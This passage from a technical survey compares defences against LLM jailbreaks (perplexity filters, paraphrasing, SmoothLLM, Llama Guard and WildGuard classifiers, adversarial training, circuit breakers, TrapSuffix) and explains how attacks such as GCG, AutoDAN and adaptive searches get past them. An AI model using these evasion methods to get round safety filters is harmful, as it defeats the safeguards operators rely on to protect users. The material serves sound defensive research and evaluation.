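With $\alpha = 0.1$, GCG's texts almost always passed the basic filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and the attack worked much less often. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten helped. The attack then succeeded 52 per cent of the time without a filter, and 32 per cent of its texts passed the windowed filter, so at most 32 per cent of these attacks could have succeeded with that filter in place.

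Jain and colleagues concluded that existing searches could not easily satisfy both terms, and warned that better searches might. The two AutoDAN methods appeared soon afterwards. Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN (Liu) against a filter whose threshold also came from AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of answers without a refusal phrase.

| Model | GCG, no filter | GCG, with filter | AutoDAN, no filter | AutoDAN, with filter |
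|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97 | 39 | 98 | 98 |
| Guanaco-7B | 98 | 41 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45 | 0 | 61 | 61 |

The filter had no effect on AutoDAN's prompts. It was also less effective against GCG on Vicuna and Guanaco than in Jain and colleagues' test, possibly because Liu and colleagues stopped each GCG search as soon as it succeeded. On a model that is easy to jailbreak, the suffix might still contain much of its starting text, a row of exclamation marks, which is quite predictable. The two groups may also have scored the messages with different models.

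Gibberish can also pass a perplexity filter if enough readable text surrounds it. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter against the random search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which adds a computed suffix to a long set of handwritten rules. The attack succeeded on 94, 85 and 77 per cent of requests to three open models, with or without the filter. The rules probably kept the prompt's average perplexity low, in which case a windowed filter might have done better.

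### Comparing attacks at equal fluency and compute

A perplexity filter is awkward as a standard for comparing attacks, because its verdict depends on the model that computes the score. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, by Boreiko and colleagues, replaces that model with counts of short token sequences in a collection of about a trillion tokens. With pairs of tokens, for example, the probability of a token given the one before it is

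$$p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(x_{i-1}, x_i)}{\text{count}(x_{i-1})}$$

If "riddle" occurs 10,000 times and "about" follows it 2,000 times, "about" has a probability of 0.2 after "riddle". The score does not depend on which chatbot is under attack, and a researcher can see which pair of tokens made a text fail.

Boreiko and colleagues set a limit on this score that nearly all ordinary text meets, and another on the computation each attack could use. They then adapted existing attacks to both limits. The adapted attacks succeeded less often against safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported. But searches that replace individual tokens still did better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. The successful texts often relied on rare token pairs, including some typical of computer code or online forums.

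Token replacement can get past a perplexity filter, even though GCG fails against one. GCG's search has no reason to avoid unlikely text. A search that excludes such text from the start can still find attacks, but fewer of them. This constrained search also ignores longer-range meaning, so its text can stay within the perplexity limit without forming a sensible paragraph.

### Changing the input

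In a paraphrasing defence, a second model rewrites the user's message before it reaches the chatbot, so the chatbot receives a different string of tokens from the one the search optimised. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each message in at most 100 tokens. The table gives GCG's success rates in per cent.

| Model | Attack | Attack, paraphrased | Request without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
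| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing the prompt cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna and Guanaco to about the rate for the plain request. The rate fell only slightly on Alpaca, which complies with almost any request. The drop came from cases where ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, refused to paraphrase a harmful request and Alpaca received the refusal as its prompt.

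Readable prompts survive paraphrasing much better than garbled suffixes. In a test by Liu and colleagues on 100 requests to Vicuna, paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 97 to 6 per cent, but AutoDAN's only from 97 to 68. The paraphraser usually dropped GCG's suffix, but it kept the meaning of AutoDAN's prompt, which seems to be what makes that prompt work.

Paraphrasing also lowers the quality of ordinary answers, by about 10 per cent on Vicuna and 15 per cent on Guanaco in tests by Jain and colleagues. ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered the instruction instead of rewriting it, and Vicuna then responded to that answer by thanking the user for the information.

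An attacker could also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as a white-box paraphraser and found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. An attacker who can't see the paraphraser's weights or instructions would find this harder, and the example doesn't show how often a complete attack would succeed.

Results from one chatbot may not carry over to another. Niloy and Rahaman had each model paraphrase its own input before answering, and tested this on 20 handwritten jailbreaks. The success rate fell from 45 to 5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50 to 60 per cent on Mistral-7B. There is no sign that paraphrasing helped Mistral, though the rise was only two more successes and could easily be chance. The scores also come from the same keyword judge that missed refusals with curly apostrophes.

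Retokenisation, a milder change, keeps the text but splits some words into smaller tokens at random, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues found that moderate splitting cut GCG's success rate from 79 to 52 per cent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 per cent on Guanaco. But it also lowered the quality of ordinary answers and raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6 to 11 per cent, perhaps because safety training rarely includes words split this way.

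SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several copies of a message and randomly changes some characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. This works if the changes disrupt the attack text but still let the chatbot understand the message.

Suppose SmoothLLM uses five copies, and each altered copy independently has a 20 per cent chance of jailbreaking the riddle bot. The chance that at least three succeed is

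$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

If each copy of a fragile attack has a 20 per cent chance of success, the majority vote cuts the attack's overall chance to about 6 per cent. But the vote slightly strengthens robust attacks. A readable prompt that tolerates spelling mistakes might have an 80 per cent chance with each copy, which the vote would raise to about 94 per cent.

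Du and colleagues compared SmoothLLM with other defences on 100 harmful requests to each of three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. They used GPT-4o as the judge. The table averages their results over the three models and gives success rates in per cent.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN (Liu) | Random search | Added delay, seconds | Added memory, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 46 | 85 | – | – |
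| Perplexity filter | 5 | 46 | 85 | 0.1 | 13.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 4 | 38 | 51 | 38.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama Guard on inputs | 12 | 31 | 40 | 0.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama Guard on outputs | 15 | 27 | 36 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| WildGuard on inputs | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.3 | 28.9 |
| WildGuard on outputs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 29.0 |

On average, SmoothLLM stopped most GCG attacks but was much less effective against AutoDAN. It cut AutoDAN's success rate from 29 to 7 per cent on Llama 3, but only from 61 to 60 per cent on Qwen. SmoothLLM's delay of nearly 39 seconds would be too long for most chat services.

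### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate model trained to recognise harmful messages or answers. Llama Guard and WildGuard in the table are open classifiers. An input classifier has an advantage against suffix attacks because the prompt still contains the harmful request in plain words, so the classifier can recognise the topic whatever the suffix is. An output classifier reads the answer, so it can catch a successful jailbreak regardless of the attack text.

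If a classifier is added, an attack has to get past both the chatbot and the classifier. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of jailbreaking the chatbot and the classifier independently misses 10 per cent of successful attacks, the attacker succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The two failures may not be independent, though, because one unusual phrasing can mislead both models. An attacker can also optimise against the classifier, as the AI agent's methods in *Claudini* did.

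The benefit depends on the classifier. In Du and colleagues' test, WildGuard stopped nearly everything, while Llama Guard let through about a third or more of the AutoDAN and random search attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Llama Guard also missed most jailbreaks when it was used as a judge. The table doesn't report how often any of the defences wrongly refused requests, so it can't distinguish an accurate classifier from one that is merely strict.

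Even a small error rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 messages in a million are attacks, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other messages. It catches 95 attacks and refuses about 10,000 harmless messages. With the basic perplexity filter's average error rate of 6 per cent, about 63,000 harmless messages would be refused. An operator can reduce these refusals by sending flagged messages for a second check, which takes more computation.

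### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data and teaches the model to refuse them. If it works, an attacker has to find a text unlike those in training. Producing enough attacks is difficult because a GCG suffix can take hours to find and the suffixes need updating as the model changes.

Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by using harmful requests written by people. Further training on these reduced Alpaca's compliance with plain harmful requests from 95 to 89 per cent, but GCG's success rate fell only from 96 to 95 per cent. A stronger version, which also penalised harmful answers directly, left the model repeating the same token on almost every prompt. When Liu and colleagues repeated the first version on Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 94 per cent of requests and AutoDAN on 93 per cent.

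Neither group trained on computed suffixes, so these results give little evidence about how well that works. *HarmBench* did train on them, using R2D2, which keeps a pool of attack texts and continues to update them with GCG while the model learns to refuse them. The resulting model resists GCG well, but TAP, whose prompts look nothing like GCG's suffixes, still succeeded on most requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues later succeeded on every request they tried, using a prompt adapted to the model.

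Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the model's hidden states instead of teaching it to refuse. Training pushes these states towards a right angle with the original model's when the text is harmful, and keeps the two as close as possible when it is harmless. A model that starts to write something harmful should then produce nonsense.

When a defence stops a compliant opening from leading to a useful answer, the token-forcing loss becomes a weaker guide for the attack. The REINFORCE attack of Geisler and colleagues scores whole answers instead, and it raised the success rate from 2 to 50 per cent on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Most of the apparent protection against the standard attack therefore came from the attack using the wrong target.

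### Traps for suffix searches

Du and colleagues designed TrapSuffix, called Snare in a later version, to mislead the search for a suffix. They choose 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tune the model to steer the search towards them. A suffix that contains a trap should either fail or be easy to recognise.

Four terms in the training loss produce this effect. Two of them act on the attacker's loss, $\mathcal{L}$. For a random suffix $S$ and a copy $S'$ in which a trap replaces a token, they are

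$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}(S') - \mathcal{L}(S) + 0.42\big) \quad \text{and} \quad 2 - \mathcal{L}(S')$$

The first term rewards the model for making the trap suffix look better to an attacker than the ordinary one. The second term raises the loss of the trap suffix, so that choosing it doesn't lead to a jailbreak. Suppose the attacker's loss is 1.4 with the trap suffix and 1.5 with the ordinary one. The terms are then 0.32 and 0.6, for a total of 0.92. While the first term is above zero, the $\mathcal{L}(S')$ parts of the two terms cancel, so the sum is $2.42 - \mathcal{L}(S)$. Training therefore raises the loss of ordinary suffixes until the trap is better by 0.42, and then raises the loss of the trap as well.

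The third term makes the gradient favour the trap tokens, so they rank high on a GCG shortlist. The fourth trains the model to give a harmless answer instead of refusing when its input contains a trap. If the riddle bot replies "Clocks have two hands", a search that stops at the first answer without a refusal phrase ends with a useless suffix. With AutoDAN, 96 to 100 per cent of the answers that looked successful to the attacker were harmless.

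The paper's abstract gives an average success rate below 0.01 per cent, but the results show 0.01, which is 1 per cent. This rate also excludes harmful answers if the attack text contained a trap, because Du and colleagues count those attacks as traced. Across five attacks on three models, with 100 requests each, the defended models gave 124 harmful answers, of which 109 were traced. Attacks therefore produced a harmful answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent without a defence.

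That is still a large reduction. But tracing protects people only if the operator checks for traps before delivering the answer, and that check could block ordinary messages that happen to contain a trap. Du and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary text, which was zero, so a single trap token flags a message. The percentile guarantees only that at least 80 per cent of ordinary texts contain no traps.

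TrapSuffix adds about 16 megabytes of memory and almost no delay. Its effect on general ability was mixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Llama 3, 1.5 on Qwen and 4.2 on Vicuna. These tests don't measure whether the model refuses more harmless requests. TrapSuffix doesn't address handwritten prompts or other attacks that don't search for a suffix.

Du and colleagues tried an adaptive attack in which GCG used information about all the traps to avoid them. It never succeeded on 25 requests to Qwen, even with 4,000 steps. But GCG was a weak choice of attack, because it succeeded on only 4 of 25 requests without the defence. Even an attack with a true success rate of 11 per cent would fail on all 25 requests about one time in 20. Random search would have tested the defence harder, since it succeeded on 94 per cent of requests to undefended Qwen.

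### Stored attacks and new searches

The simplest way to test a defence is to collect texts that jailbreak the undefended model and send them to the defended one. This overstates the defence's strength because the texts come from a search against the undefended model. Nearly any change to the model or its input will stop some of them from working, even if the defended model is just as easy to jailbreak with other texts.

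Zou and colleagues' GCG attacks succeeded more than half the time when run directly on Llama 2, but in Meade and colleagues' tests, suffixes optimised on Vicuna did not raise the success rate on Llama 2. If a defence were tested only with suffixes made for the original model, replacing Vicuna with Llama 2 would look like a perfect defence.

Du and colleagues' results show the same problem in a real defence. They ran an attack designed to produce transferable suffixes on the original models, then sent the suffixes to the versions trained with TrapSuffix. The success rate was zero on all three. When they ran the attack on the defended models themselves, it produced 91 harmful answers from 300 requests. All 91 texts contained traps, so the defence could identify them, but a test with only the stored suffixes would have suggested there were none to identify.

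In an adaptive test, the attacker runs a new search against the complete system, including its filters, paraphrasers and classifiers. The attacker may also need a new objective to get past circuit breakers, or a different kind of text to get past perplexity filters. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attacks broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

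The same limit applies when a developer reports how a new model handles a fixed set of known jailbreaks. If the model gives a harmful answer to one text in 100, those texts have mostly stopped working. This is useful to know because many people copy published prompts and never run a search, and repeating the test can show whether an update has brought back an old weakness. But developers can train on known jailbreaks or block them, and neither necessarily makes a new one harder to find. To estimate how hard that is, developers have to run new searches against the released system and report how much computation and how many queries each one used. They also need to report the share of harmless requests that the same system refuses, ideally including questions on the same topics as the harmful ones.
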